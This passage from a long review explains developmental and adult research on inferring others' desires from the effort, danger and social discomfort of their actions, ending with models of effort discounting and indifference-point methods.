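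A change to the design could separate the two explanations. Suppose there were four barriers requiring 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of effort. For target A, the agent would accept 1 unit and refuse 3, and for target B, it would accept 5 and refuse 7. The agent would still approach the two targets equally often and refuse them equally often, but it would never face the same barrier for both. Infants who infer value from effort should still expect it to choose B. Infants who can only compare its responses to matching barriers would have nothing to compare, and should look equally long at either choice.

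## Danger, cheaper options and the limits of infants' inferences

In the gap experiment, a wider gap was both more tiring to jump and easier to fall into. Liu, Pepe and colleagues separated danger from effort by keeping the gap's width the same and changing only its depth, and so how far the agent would have dropped in a fall. The agent never fell, and it jumped deep and shallow trenches with exactly the same movement.

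### Trenches of different depths

Thirty-two 13-month-olds first watched a ball roll into each of three trenches. It landed intact in the shallow trench, broke into 5 pieces in the medium one and shattered into 100 pieces in the deep one. The agent then jumped or refused to jump in the same pattern as in the barrier experiment, with deeper trenches in place of higher barriers. When it later chose between the targets on flat ground, the infants looked for 24.60 seconds if it chose the target it had risked less for and 21.51 seconds if it chose the one it had risked more for (p = 0.039).

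This difference is small, and the statistical evidence for it is no stronger than for the results with barriers, ramps and gaps. But the design is better controlled, because infants who attended only to the path, speed or height of the jumps would have had no reason to expect either choice.

Liu, Pepe and colleagues also tested whether infants expect agents to avoid danger when two goals are equally good. The agent first jumped over trenches of similar, medium depth to reach two identical-looking targets. Then one target stood behind a shallow trench and the other behind a deep one.

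| Age | Version | Infants | Looking when agent jumped deep trench | Looking when agent jumped shallow trench | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | Laboratory, ball shatters | 30 | 26.50 s | 21.64 s | Yes |
| 12 to 15 months | Online, soft ball | 42 | 22.35 s | 17.55 s | Yes |
| 10 months | Laboratory, ball shatters | 30 | 24.97 s | 20.31 s | Yes |
| 10 months | Online, soft ball | 40 | 16.03 s | 18.22 s | No |

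Because the soft ball squashed when it landed and then sprang back into shape, infants in the online version could not have learned during the session that deep trenches break things. The deep trench also did not attract attention by itself, since the 13-month-olds in the laboratory looked longer at the shallow trench when a star wiggled above each one with no agent present.

Infants might watch a dangerous jump more closely without expecting the agent to avoid it. Liu, Pepe and colleagues checked this possibility against the first experiment, where infants were equally attentive to all the jumps and refusals, whatever the depth of the trench. But the agent in that experiment never jumped the deepest trench, so the check is incomplete.

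### Two ways to count danger

Liu, Pepe and colleagues suggest two ways of adding danger to the equation for utility. The simpler one treats danger as another unpleasant feature of the action, D, and subtracts it along with the effort:

U = R − C − D

The other considers what might happen. Each possible outcome has a value and a probability, and the agent adds up the values, weighted by their probabilities, before subtracting the effort. If the agent falls with probability p, and a fall does harm worth L, then:

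U = (1 − p)R − pL − C

Suppose a jump takes 1 unit of effort, and a fall does 20 units of harm in the deep trench and 2 in the shallow one. If the agent falls one time in ten, it should jump the deep trench only for a reward above 3.3 and the shallow one only for a reward above 1.3. If it falls one time in a hundred, these thresholds drop to 1.2 and 1.0. So an observer who considers probabilities learns much less from a nimble agent's jump over a deep trench than from a clumsy agent's, while an observer who just dislikes depth would draw the same conclusion from both. We can't tell from the trench experiments which kind of observer infants are, because the agent was equally successful at every jump.

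### Ten-month-olds, walking and falling

Liu, Pepe and colleagues also tested whether 32 ten-month-olds infer value from danger. The infants looked about equally long when the agent chose the target it had risked less for (19.51 seconds) and when it chose the other (19.15 seconds).

A direct comparison of 10- and 13-month-olds found no reliable difference on this test (p = 0.42), so the results don't establish that infants acquire the ability between those ages. The evidence for a change with age comes from the experiments on avoiding danger, where the older infants responded differently from the younger ones when the researchers pooled all 142 infants (p = 0.015). However, one of the two groups of 10-month-olds in those experiments succeeded.

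Learning to walk might contribute to the change, if there is one. Most ten-month-olds can't yet stand or walk alone, and Liu, Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants learn about drops from their own experience of moving around, or from how their caregivers react. According to the review *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, babies are not wary of heights at first, and experience of moving around seems to play a large part in making them wary. Mothers notice that, for a while after starting to crawl, their babies would fall off a bed if nobody stopped them.

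But infants can't simply be expecting others to act as they would themselves. In laboratory tests, 12-month-olds who have just begun to walk step over the edge of a 90-centimeter drop about half the time. Some of the infants who expected an animated figure to avoid a deep trench might well have walked into one. Infants may learn that falling is bad before they learn which drops they can manage on foot. Comparing walkers and non-walkers of the same age would show whether walking affects these expectations independently of age.

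### Three bananas or one, a high wall or a low one

If infants think that agents maximize reward minus cost, they should expect an agent to choose the larger reward when the costs are equal, and the less costly option when the rewards are equal. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues tested both predictions in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (2020) with ten-month-olds, the age group that had inferred value from effort in work by Liu, Ullman and colleagues.

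In the first experiment, an agent repeatedly approached a banana instead of a strawberry, or the reverse. The infants then saw it choose between a single item and a group of three, all of the kind it had been approaching and equally easy to reach. In the second, the agent jumped a low wall for a banana on one side and a high wall for a banana on the other. Then bananas appeared behind both walls at once, and the agent chose one. The third experiment repeated the second without sound effects, in case the sounds had kept drawing infants back to the screen. Each experiment had 24 infants.

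| Choice | Looking at the worse option | Looking at the better option | Bayes factor | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item or three | 14.98 s | 19.31 s | 73.45 | 0.058 |
| High or low wall, with sound | 29.93 s | 27.13 s | 5.38 | 0.216 |
| High or low wall, silent | 21.01 s | 25.51 s | 2.59 | 0.29 |

The first experiment's Bayes factor of 73 is strong evidence of an effect. It means the results are 73 times as probable if there is an effect as they are if there is none. The t-test, however, falls just short of significance. It compares the difference only with the variation among these 24 infants, and on that basis even the best-fitting effect size would make the results only about 7 times as probable as no effect would. The Bayes factor of 73 must therefore depend on further assumptions about how looking times vary, though these may be sound.

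The difference in the first experiment contradicts the prediction. The infants looked longer when the agent took three items, as if that choice surprised them. Yet ten-month-olds who can crawl to one of two containers of crackers reliably go to the one with more. Perhaps infants don't assume that other agents also want more. Or the group of three may have held their attention because it was new; the agent had previously approached only single items.

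The two wall experiments gave different results. In the version with sound, the Bayes factor slightly favored an effect in the predicted direction, but only 14 of the 24 infants looked longer when the agent jumped the high wall. An analysis of first looks alone gave a Bayes factor of 245, but Schlingloff and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the data. In the silent version, the same analysis gave 0.49, and overall looking time tended in the opposite direction. The combined data from all 48 infants showed no sign that they expected the agent to choose the lower wall.

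### Why infants might not expect the cheaper choice

Schlingloff and colleagues offer two main explanations for the wall results. One is that infants of this age don't compare goals. They may see an agent work hard to reach something and conclude that the agent values it, while ignoring whatever the agent didn't approach. This fits their success when there is one goal and two ways to reach it, because they need only consider whether the agent could have reached that goal more easily. It can also fit the barrier results, because those infants saw the agent's efforts for each target separately and could have formed an impression of each before the test. If this explanation is right, ten-month-olds should not expect an agent to choose the goal that is easier to reach, even when the two goals are obviously worth the same.

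The other explanation is that the infants did infer value from effort, and this interfered with the test. They had watched the agent jump a high wall for one banana and a low wall for the other, so they may have decided that the banana behind the high wall was better, in which case either choice would make sense.

This second explanation is weaker than it first appears. The observer in the earlier worked example thinks rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely and sets β at 1. Suppose jumping the low wall takes 1 unit of effort and jumping the high wall takes 5. After seeing the agent jump each wall once, she estimates that the banana behind the high wall is worth 5.3 and the other 3.8. That difference of 1.5 is less than the 4 extra units of effort, so she still gives an 81% chance that the agent will take the banana behind the low wall, compared with 98% if she knew that both were worth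 the same. An infant who reasons like this observer should therefore still expect the agent to choose the low wall, but less strongly. But an experiment with 24 infants could easily miss a weakened expectation.

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving infants good evidence that the goals are equal, for example by showing them the bananas swapping places. Infants should then expect the easier choice if the high wall had misled them, but not if they don't compare goals. The trench experiments on avoiding danger came close to this design, because the agent had jumped trenches of the same depths for both targets. But ten-month-olds passed one version and failed the other, so the question remains open at that age.

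### Cheaper choices in the second year

There is better evidence that older infants expect people to choose the option that takes less effort. In *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?*, Scott and Baillargeon (2013) showed 16-month-olds a woman who took one of two identical toy pigs, sometimes the left and sometimes the right, so she seemed to have no preference. Then one pig was put under a transparent cover, which she would have to lift, and the other in an open container. Infants looked for 19.7 seconds if she reached for the covered pig and 13.7 seconds if she reached for the uncovered one.

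In another condition, the woman had always taken a toy apple instead of a pig, and now the apple was under the cover. Infants looked longer if she went for the easily reached pig (18.1 seconds against 13.1). They seemed to expect her to make the extra effort for a toy she preferred, but not when the toys were the same. This is close to the full comparison of rewards and costs, but only eight infants saw each event in each condition, so the estimates are rough. Getting the apple also took only one extra step, so we don't know whether infants would expect her to give up on it if it became much harder to get.

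Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, used eye tracking to test which goal infants expect an agent to choose before it has chosen. Judging a completed choice may be harder, because infants must compare it with what could have happened instead. The 48 infants, aged 14 to 16 months, saw an agent go through a door in a wall to reach a ball, which was sometimes near and sometimes far. In the test, both doors in the wall opened, with a ball behind each. The agent began to move, and then the picture froze for 10 seconds.

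Infants spent 60.6% of their time looking at the balls on the nearer one, with a Bayes factor of 73.6 against an even split. When the balls were absent, they spent 53.5% of the time on the nearer door, which was not clearly different from half (a Bayes factor of 0.4). A direct comparison of the two conditions gave a Bayes factor of 0.8, which is no evidence of a difference, so the balls may not have affected where the infants looked. The results therefore don't establish that the infants cared about the cost of reaching a goal, and not just about whatever was nearest.

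The infants may have searched for a ball near the agent and stopped at the first one they found. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues suggest testing this with a ball that is closer in a straight line but takes more effort to reach. An infant who looks for the nearest object would look at that ball, while an infant who works out the effort needed to reach each ball would look at the other.

Infants don't always expect an agent to spare itself effort, either. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds expected two agents to take the easier route when each had to clear its own obstacle. When the harder route had a single large block that both agents could push together, infants expected them to take that route instead, and looked longer when they took the easier, separate one (7.46 seconds against 5.97). The infants may have counted working together as a reward, or they may simply have expected agents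 to cooperate when they can. When both routes required cooperation, infants showed no clear expectation of the easier one. But the difference in effort was smaller in that experiment (two pushes against three, instead of one against three), so they may not have noticed it.

Related experiments suggest that 12-month-olds struggle to understand actions that save someone else effort. In Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, a helper opened doors so that another agent could take a shorter path to a strawberry. The infants did not clearly expect the helper to open the door that would save the other agent more effort (Bayes factor 0.54). They also looked about equally long whether the helper moved an obstacle out of the agent's way or moved one that blocked nothing (Bayes factor 0.11). But they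 did expect the agent itself to take the direct path once it was clear (Bayes factor 324). The first result might mean that infants don't compare two options. The second suggests a more basic difficulty understanding what the helper was trying to do, because one of the two actions didn't help at all.

### Jumping over or going around

Infants seem able to compare two ways of reaching the same goal, even when the actions are of different kinds. A high jump clearly takes more effort than a low one, but it is harder to tell whether jumping over a wall takes more effort than walking around it. An observer who assumes that an agent takes the easier way can find out by watching which one it chooses.

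In *Ten-month-olds infer relative costs of different goal-directed actions*, Pomiechowska and Csibra (2020) first checked that infants notice the difference between the two actions. Twelve infants watched an agent use one action to get past a wall and looked longer when it switched to the other (29.08 seconds against 17.75).

Another 12 infants then saw an agent jump over a wall 2 units high and go around a second wall 4 units high. Both walls were 20 units long, so going around took the same effort each time. If the agent saves effort, jumping 2 units must be easier than going around, and jumping 4 units must be harder. The agent should therefore jump any wall lower than 2 units and go around any wall higher than 4. In the test, the agent went around a new second wall. Infants looked for 23.97 seconds when this wall was half a unit high and 16.00 seconds when it was 8 units high. Eleven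 of the 12 looked longer when the wall was lower.

The result is strong for such a small sample (p = 0.002), but it probably overestimates the size of the effect. Pomiechowska and Csibra had planned to check the data after 12 infants and to stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, and studies that do this tend to stop when the effect happens to look large.

The infants may also have ignored effort and learned a simpler rule, that this agent jumps low walls and goes around high ones. Pomiechowska and Csibra planned a follow-up to see whether infants are surprised when the agent jumps a wall that it could more easily go around. But infants who had learned the simpler rule would be surprised by that too. A more decisive test would make a 4-unit-high wall so long that going around it took more effort than jumping. Infants who consider effort should then expect the agent to jump.

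In this experiment, infants could learn about costs from the agent's choices, but not about how much it valued the goal, which stayed the same throughout. The study is therefore useful evidence only about how infants infer costs.

### Whom a helper helps first

People also judge how much someone cares about another person by what they do for them. In four experiments with 52 infants each, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14- and 15-month-olds do this too (*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*). When a character needed help, the infants expected it to come from the character who had helped it before, rather than from one who had hindered it. They had no such expectation when the character in need was new. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants take helping as a sign of a relationship rather than of a generally kind disposition.

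In the third experiment, the helper chose between the character it had helped before and a new one, and infants looked equally long at either choice. This would be reasonable, since seeing the helper assist one character shows that it cares about that character to some degree but gives no information about how much it cares about the new one.

The fourth experiment included the missing comparisons. Three characters, A, B and C, each wanted a ball that was out of reach. The helper helped A when A was alone, chose B when A and B both needed help, and chose C when B and C both did. Each event happened three times, so the helper helped all three characters equally often. Then A and C needed help together for the first time. Infants looked longer when the helper chose A (8.74 seconds) than when it chose C (7.39 seconds), a difference of 0.37 standard deviations.

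Pepe and colleagues interpret this as evidence that infants place the helper's care for each character on a common scale. But infants could have expected the helper to choose C more simply, by remembering that it had passed over A three times and had never passed over C, without working out that C ranks above B and B above A. Researchers could rule this out by using a series of five characters and testing the second against the fourth, because the helper would have chosen and passed over each of those two equally often.

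The experiment also varied whom the helper put first, not how much effort it made. The helper gave every character the same kind of help, so its choices showed how it ranked them but not how much more it valued one than another. To test whether infants also judge how much a helper cares by its effort, researchers would need to show them a helper who climbs a steep hill for one character but only a gentle slope for another.

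## How children and adults tell strong desire from low cost

In the infant experiments, the obstacles were visible, and nothing suggested that some agents found them easier than others. Outside the laboratory, an observer often knows neither the cost nor the reward, and can't tell from a single climb whether the agent strongly wanted the goal or the hill was easy. But an observer who learns one of the two can infer something about the other, and children do this in both directions by the age of five or six.

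### Which treat he likes, and who can't climb

In *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues tested whether children consider costs when they infer what someone likes. Five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children inferred that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each treat once, so they weren't simply equating choosing with liking.

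An earlier report, *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (2014), describes a version with fruit. An experimenter showed 16 five- and six-year-olds that the puppet Ernie could easily climb a short box but got out of breath on a tall one. When a banana and a watermelon slice were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box, he took the watermelon. Twelve of the 16 children said he liked the banana more. To check that children weren't just picking the fruit that had moved, the researchers showed another 16 the same choices with the fruit on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie had nothing to climb. Only 7 of these children gave the corresponding answer.

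Together, Ernie's two choices put a lower and an upper limit on how much more he values the banana. But the experimenter asked only which fruit Ernie liked most, so we don't know whether the children also inferred the upper limit.

The evidence from this experiment is fairly weak. Twelve out of 16 is significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04) but not on a two-tailed one (p = 0.08), and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

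The reverse task gave a clearer result. Children learned that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. Each puppet took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, but took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. Twelve of 16 children said that Cookie Monster was the one who couldn't climb. In another version, Grover preferred clovers to daisies and Cookie Monster liked both equally, and 13 of 16 children chose Grover. If the children had been guessing, the probability of a combined result at least as lopsided as 25 out of 32 would be 0.002.

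Neither puppet tried to climb the tall box, so the children had to judge climbing ability from what each puppet gave up. Grover lost nothing by taking the cracker, so his choice would have made sense even if he were an excellent climber. Cookie Monster went without his favorite, which suggests that the climb was very hard or impossible for him. Children could also have reached the right answer with a simpler rule, that whoever goes without his favorite must be unable to reach it. This rule connects desire with ability, but it doesn't require any sense of *how much* the puppet wants the treat or how hard the climb is.

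Children can also set up situations that reveal an agent's ability. In a third experiment, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues told children which of two treats a puppet preferred and asked them to put one on a short box and the other on a tall box to find out whether the puppet could climb. Fourteen of the 16 children put the favorite on the tall box. If the favorite had been on the short box, the puppet would have taken it whether or not it could climb.

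A choice is weaker evidence of a preference when the agent doesn't know what it is choosing, and even younger children seem to understand this. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed four-year-olds two puppets that each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One then said "yuck", and the children identified it as the puppet that had never seen these fruits.

### Who could have helped

Two-year-olds can use how hard it is for someone to help to judge how willing they are to do it. In *Not So Innocent*, toddlers watched two puppets make a toy play music. One succeeded on the first try, while the other needed several attempts. Toddlers preferred to play with the more competent puppet and judged it nicer. Both puppets then refused to help the child's parent work the toy. The toddlers still preferred to play with the competent puppet, but judged the less competent one nicer.

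The reasoning follows from the earlier point that refusing to make a small effort reveals more than refusing to make a large one. Suppose working the toy takes the competent puppet 1 unit of effort and the other puppet 4. The competent puppet's refusal shows that it values helping at less than 1. The other puppet's refusal shows only that it values helping at less than 4, so it might care a good deal and still find the job too hard.

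The toddlers' judgments make two simpler explanations unlikely. If they only felt sorry for the puppet that struggled, they should have called it nicer from the start. If they thought that whoever is good with toys is also good in other ways, they should have kept calling the competent puppet nicer after the refusals. They also chose different puppets for the two questions, wanting to play with one but thinking the other was nicer.

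Younger toddlers seem to consider how much someone needs help. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, showed 16-month-olds two figures trying to push boulders uphill, one on a 15-degree slope and the other on a 60-degree slope. A different helper pushed each figure. When an experimenter held up pictures of both helpers, 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the one who had helped on the steeper slope (p = 0.041).

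Another experiment makes it less likely that toddlers liked this helper because it took on the harder push and so looked stronger. The two figures faced the same task, but earlier events had shown that one was weaker. Toddlers looked more at the helper who had aided the weaker figure. They seem to understand that the same hill can take more effort for one agent than for another. An observer must also understand this to tell a strong desire from an easy climb.

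### From danger to desire, and back

The children in these studies chose between two answers, but adults can also say how much they think someone likes a thing. Jara-Ettinger, Schulz and Tenenbaum developed the naive utility calculus into a detailed model of such judgments in *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (2020). They report that the model accurately predicts how people infer costs and rewards together, even in scenes with several objects and episodes of action.

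People may still be better at predicting what someone will do for a reward than at inferring the reward from what they did. Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022), in *What Could Go Wrong*, tested both abilities in 108 adults and 36 children aged six and seven. Participants saw a character named Wendi, who could jump over trenches to reach objects. As in the infant experiments on danger, the trenches differed only in depth, here from 1 to 7 units.

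To test how people infer reward from danger, the researchers showed participants Wendi jumping one trench for an object and refusing another that was 2 units deeper. Participants then rated on a slider how much she liked the object. In the reverse task, they learned how much she liked an object and estimated the deepest trench she would jump for it. They also rated how she would feel while jumping each trench, and predicted which of two trenches she would jump with identical objects behind them.

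| What participants judged | Change in rating for each | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy Wendi feels while jumping | unit of depth | −6.0 | −7.0 |
| How likely she is to jump the shallower trench | unit of difference in depth | +12.1 | +12.7 |
| How much she likes an object | unit of depth she jumped for it | +2.8 | −1.5 (not significant) |
| How deep a trench she would jump | step up in liking, out of seven | +11.8 | +7.0 |

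Adults inferred greater liking from greater danger, but only weakly. They rated Wendi's liking for an object about 11 points higher out of 100 when she jumped the deepest trench for it than when she jumped the shallowest. In the opposite task, they estimated how deep a trench she would jump for an object, and their estimates were about 71 points higher for the object she liked most than for the one she liked least.

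Part of this gap probably comes from the tasks' design. In the prediction task, Wendi's feelings about the objects ranged from strong dislike to strong liking, so people had reason to use the whole slider. In the inference task, she had jumped a trench for every object, so she presumably liked them all, and sensible answers would fall in the upper half of the scale. Even so, 11 points is a small part of that half.

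The children's result is more puzzling, because they used sliders competently in the other tasks and 13-month-olds in the study by Liu, Pepe and colleagues appeared to infer value from similar trenches. Gjata and colleagues suggest that children may have taken the question "How does she feel about this thing?" to be about the jump or the whole situation. If so, they would give lower ratings for deeper trenches, and their ratings did lean slightly that way (p = 0.096).

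The infants also had an easier task, because they only had to expect the agent to choose one target over the other, while the children had to place each object separately on a scale. Researchers could test both explanations by asking children which of two objects Wendi likes more. The children might well succeed, since slightly younger children did well with the puppets and boxes.

### How hard did that look?

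To infer desire from cost, an observer needs an estimate of the cost. In the trench study, the distance Wendi could fall predicted adults' and children's judgments better than their own ratings of how she would feel about falling. They may have used the depth directly, without working out how much she minded it. But depth and the ratings of her feelings were so closely related that the study can't separate their effects well.

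Mental effort is harder to see than a physical obstacle such as a trench. Székely and Michael (2023), in *Perceiving others' cognitive effort through movement*, studied how people judge it using captchas, the strings of blurry letters that websites ask visitors to decipher. Participants watched videos in which asterisks appeared one by one, as if someone were typing the answer, though a computer program had produced the typing. They then rated the person's effort from 1 to 7. These videos never showed the captchas, so participants couldn't judge the difficulty directly.

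In the first experiment, with 259 adults, the captchas had 3, 6, 10 or 12 characters and were typed either fast or slowly. People thought that longer captchas took more effort, and that captchas of the same length took more effort when typed slowly. But longer captchas and slower typing both took more time, so time alone could explain much of these judgments.

In Székely and Michael's second experiment, 203 adults watched videos of equal duration in which one person typed twice as many characters as the other. Ratings rose with duration (8.7, 13.5 or 17.5 seconds), but the number of characters made no consistent difference. In the shortest videos, people thought the faster typist was working harder, and in the longest videos they thought the slower one was.

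People may still have used the other cues. Typing more characters in the same time means typing faster. If extra characters suggest more work but faster typing suggests easier work, the two cues could cancel out. One comparison in the first experiment supports this possibility. A slow 3-character captcha and a fast 10-character one both took 8 seconds, but people gave the slow one a median rating of 4 and the fast one a median of 3.

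Time is a reasonable cue to effort when someone concentrates throughout, but a person can also be slow because she is distracted or in no hurry. Székely and Michael suggest adding a long pause in the middle of the typing to see whether people still count the extra time as effort. They did not test whether the ratings were accurate, which would require comparing them with reports from people who had really solved the captchas.

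An observer who judges desire by time could easily be wrong. If two people want a job equally and one fills in the application in an hour while the other takes a day, the slower one will seem to have put in more effort and so to want the job more. (Hesitation before a choice is different, since it may mean that the options are close in value.) Comparing people with their own usual behavior is one way to reduce the error. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality*, propose that observers do something like this for movement, by learning how an agent normally moves and judging the efficiency of its movements against that.

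### Awkwardness as a cost

Some costs depend on who else is involved. Two people who buy one burrito can take bites from the same end, fetch a knife and cut it in half, or leave without eating. Sharing bites is easy for a couple but awkward for colleagues. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, add this awkwardness to the usual equation:

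U = reward − effort − discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here, risk is how much an action exposes two people to each other, for example through saliva or private information. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 (most formal) to 1 (most intimate), and γ controls how discomfort falls as intimacy rises. The full model also weights each part of the utility separately.

Suppose sharing bites causes 3 units of discomfort between colleagues but only 0.5 between partners, while cutting the burrito causes none. If colleagues share bites, the burrito must be worth more than 3 to them, and fetching a knife must take more than 3 units of effort, or they would have cut it instead. If partners share bites, both figures need only be above 0.5. But if partners leave without eating, the burrito must be worth less than 0.5 to them, because they could have shared bites.

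In six experiments, 1,554 US adults read short stories about a pair of people and gave their opinions before and after learning what the pair did. Participants took shared bites as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and refusals as stronger evidence of indifference when it was intimate. They were also more likely to infer that a knife was hard to get if the pair sharing bites had a formal relationship.

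When people didn't know a pair's relationship, they inferred that the two were close if they shared bites of food. They inferred this less strongly if the pair badly wanted the food or a knife was hard to get, since either would help explain why they shared bites.

Any such inference depends on what else the pair could have done. Chen and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.3, to list plausible alternatives for each story and to score every action for effort, risk and how well it satisfied the pair's desire. Their inverse planning model used these scores to predict how people would change their minds. Its predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average judgments on stories it had not been fitted to. When discomfort was left out of the model, its predictions barely changed with the relationship. A version with only discomfort could not explain why desire and effort changed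 what people inferred about the relationship.

These comparisons are good evidence that people consider all three factors, but they don't show that people combine them in exactly this way. Each simpler model lacked something it needed for some of the judgments, so it was bound to do badly on them. After seeing where the full model's predictions went wrong, Chen and colleagues also adjusted how it weighs the alternatives. Weights estimated from the food stories predicted judgments about sharing chapstick, sleeping under one blanket and confiding the details of a breakup almost as well (a correlation of 0.977), which is a stronger result.

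The model treats the pair as a single agent with one desire and one level of discomfort. This works when both people are happy with what they do, but one of them may be going along reluctantly. If a junior employee takes a bite because the boss offered it, an observer using this model could wrongly conclude that the employee was very hungry or that the two were close.

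## How effort lowers the value of a reward

In the examples so far, the observer reasoned from fixed effort costs, such as 3 for a barrier or 5 for a hill. Psychologists and neuroscientists measure the cost of effort to real agents by offering people and animals rewards for work and recording which offers they take. *Effort discounting* is their name for the fall in a reward's value as the effort needed to get it rises.

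### Four possible curves

Let R be the reward, E the effort as a fraction of the most the agent can manage, and V what the reward is worth once the agent has to work for it. Researchers have mainly compared four formulas for V, in which the number k sets how steeply the value falls:

- **Linear:** V = R − kE. Every extra bit of effort takes off the same amount.
- **Parabolic:** V = R − kE². Light effort costs almost nothing, and heavy effort costs a great deal.
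- **Hyperbolic:** V = R / (1 + kE). The first bit of effort does the most damage. This is the usual curve for rewards that people have to wait for.
- **Sigmoidal:** V falls slowly at first, then steeply around a turning point p, then levels off near zero.

The sigmoidal formula is the longest:

V = R × [1 − (1/(1 + exp(−k(E − p))) − 1/(1 + exp(kp))) × (1 + 1/exp(kp))]

The first fraction produces the S shape. The other terms only rescale it, so that V equals R when there is no effort.

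The table shows what happens to a reward of 10 if each curve roughly halves its value at half effort.

| Curve | E = 0.25 | E = 0.5 | E = 0.75 | E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (k = 10) | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Parabolic (k = 20) | 8.8 | 5.0 | −1.3 | −10.0 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 2) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Sigmoidal (k = 10, p = 0.5) | 9.3 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The linear and parabolic curves are versions of the earlier equation U = R − C, with the cost written as kE or kE². On these curves, a given effort takes the same amount off any reward. On the hyperbolic and sigmoidal curves, it takes off a share of the reward, so it takes off more when the reward is larger. These two curves never fall below zero, so an agent that followed one of them exactly would accept any amount of work for any reward, as long as its only alternative was worth nothing.

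### Finding the point of indifference

Researchers can't observe V directly, so they look for two offers that the agent finds equally good. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* (Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues, 2015), 14 people chose between 40 pence for no effort and a varying sum for squeezing a grip for 12 seconds. The required force ranged from 15% to 100% of each person's maximum. For each force, a program adjusted the sum in response to the person's choices to find the *indifference point*, the amount at which they were as likely to choose the squeeze as the 40 pence.

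Suppose someone is indifferent between 40 pence for no effort and 60 pence for squeezing a handgrip at 75% of their maximum strength. The effort may have lowered the value of the 60 pence reward by a fixed 20 pence or by a third, and we can't tell which from a single indifference point.

Researchers can also keep the reward fixed and vary the effort to find the hardest work a person will accept for it. Or they can skip the indifference points and fit a curve to all the choices at once. They pick a formula and a value of k, calculate V for every offer, and use the logistic rule from the earlier section to find how probable the person's actual choices would have been. They then find the k that makes those choices most probable, and do the same for each formula. A fair comparison of the formulas has to penalize the sigmoidal curve for its extra adjustable number, since a more flexible curve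 can fit almost anything a little better.

### Squeezing a grip for money

Early studies mostly assumed that effort discounting was linear, or hyperbolic like delay discounting, without testing the alternatives. Hartmann, Hager and colleagues (2013), in *Parabolic discounting of monetary rewards by physical effort*, compared linear, hyperbolic and parabolic curves using people's choices about squeezing a handgrip for money. The parabolic curve explained the choices best, both for the group and for individuals.

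In their other experiment, Klein-Flügge and colleagues compared effort with delay in the same 23 people. In one session, participants chose between a larger sum for a harder squeeze and a smaller sum for an easier one. Every squeeze lasted 12 seconds, so harder squeezes didn't take longer. In another session, the same sums came with delays of up to 75 weeks instead of squeezes.

For effort, the sigmoidal curve correctly predicted 84.0% of choices and the hyperbolic curve 76.6%. For delay, each curve correctly predicted about 71%, but the hyperbolic curve did better in the formal comparison, fitting the choices more accurately with one fewer adjustable parameter.

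With the average parameters from this study, a reward keeps 96% of its value when it requires 40% of maximum force, but only 26% when it requires 80%. A 15-week wait halves a reward's value, and another 15 weeks lowers it by only 17 more percentage points. Individuals varied widely, so these figures illustrate the shapes of the effort and delay curves better than they describe a typical person.

The evidence against the hyperbolic curve is stronger than the evidence for the sigmoidal one. Klein-Flügge and colleagues chose their offers to separate curves that start shallow from curves that start steep. The sigmoidal and parabolic curves, which both start shallow, did much better than the hyperbolic curve. They differ from each other most at very high effort, where the experiment had little power to distinguish them. In the experiment with indifference points, 10 of the 14 participants showed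 a shallow start.

Other studies have found different shapes for the relationship between effort and value. *Is Working More Costly than Waiting in Monkeys?* (2012) reports that monkeys' error rates rose linearly with the amount of work ahead. If errors are inversely related to how much the monkey values the trial, this implies a hyperbolic curve. But the longer jobs also took more time, so the researchers had to estimate how much effort lowered the reward's value by subtracting the effect of an equal wait. In *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (Costello, Yamamori and colleagues, 2025), a linear effort term predicted choices better than a quadratic one. Participants in that study had to hold the grip for only about a second, at 20% to 80% of maximum force.

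The shape of the curve probably depends on the kind of work and how long it lasts. For a sustained squeeze, the curve most likely starts shallow. This also matches everyday experience, since one flight of stairs barely puts anyone off but six flights might.

Klein-Flügge and colleagues found no sign that people who discounted effort steeply also discounted delay steeply. So an observer who knows how impatient someone is has to find out separately how much they mind hard work.

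### Mental work and button presses

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured how much money people would give up to avoid a harder mental task. They used the *N*-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and the player says whether each matches the letter N places earlier. Difficulty rises with N, from the fairly easy 1-back to the hard 4-back. After practicing, 25 younger adults (aged 18 to 30) and 25 older adults (aged 63 to 88) chose between $2 for repeating a harder level and a smaller sum, initially $1, for repeating the 1-back. The smaller sum went up when the participant chose the harder level and down when they chose the 1-back, and each adjustment was half the size of the last. Six choices located the indifference point, where the participant valued the two offers equally, to within a couple of cents.

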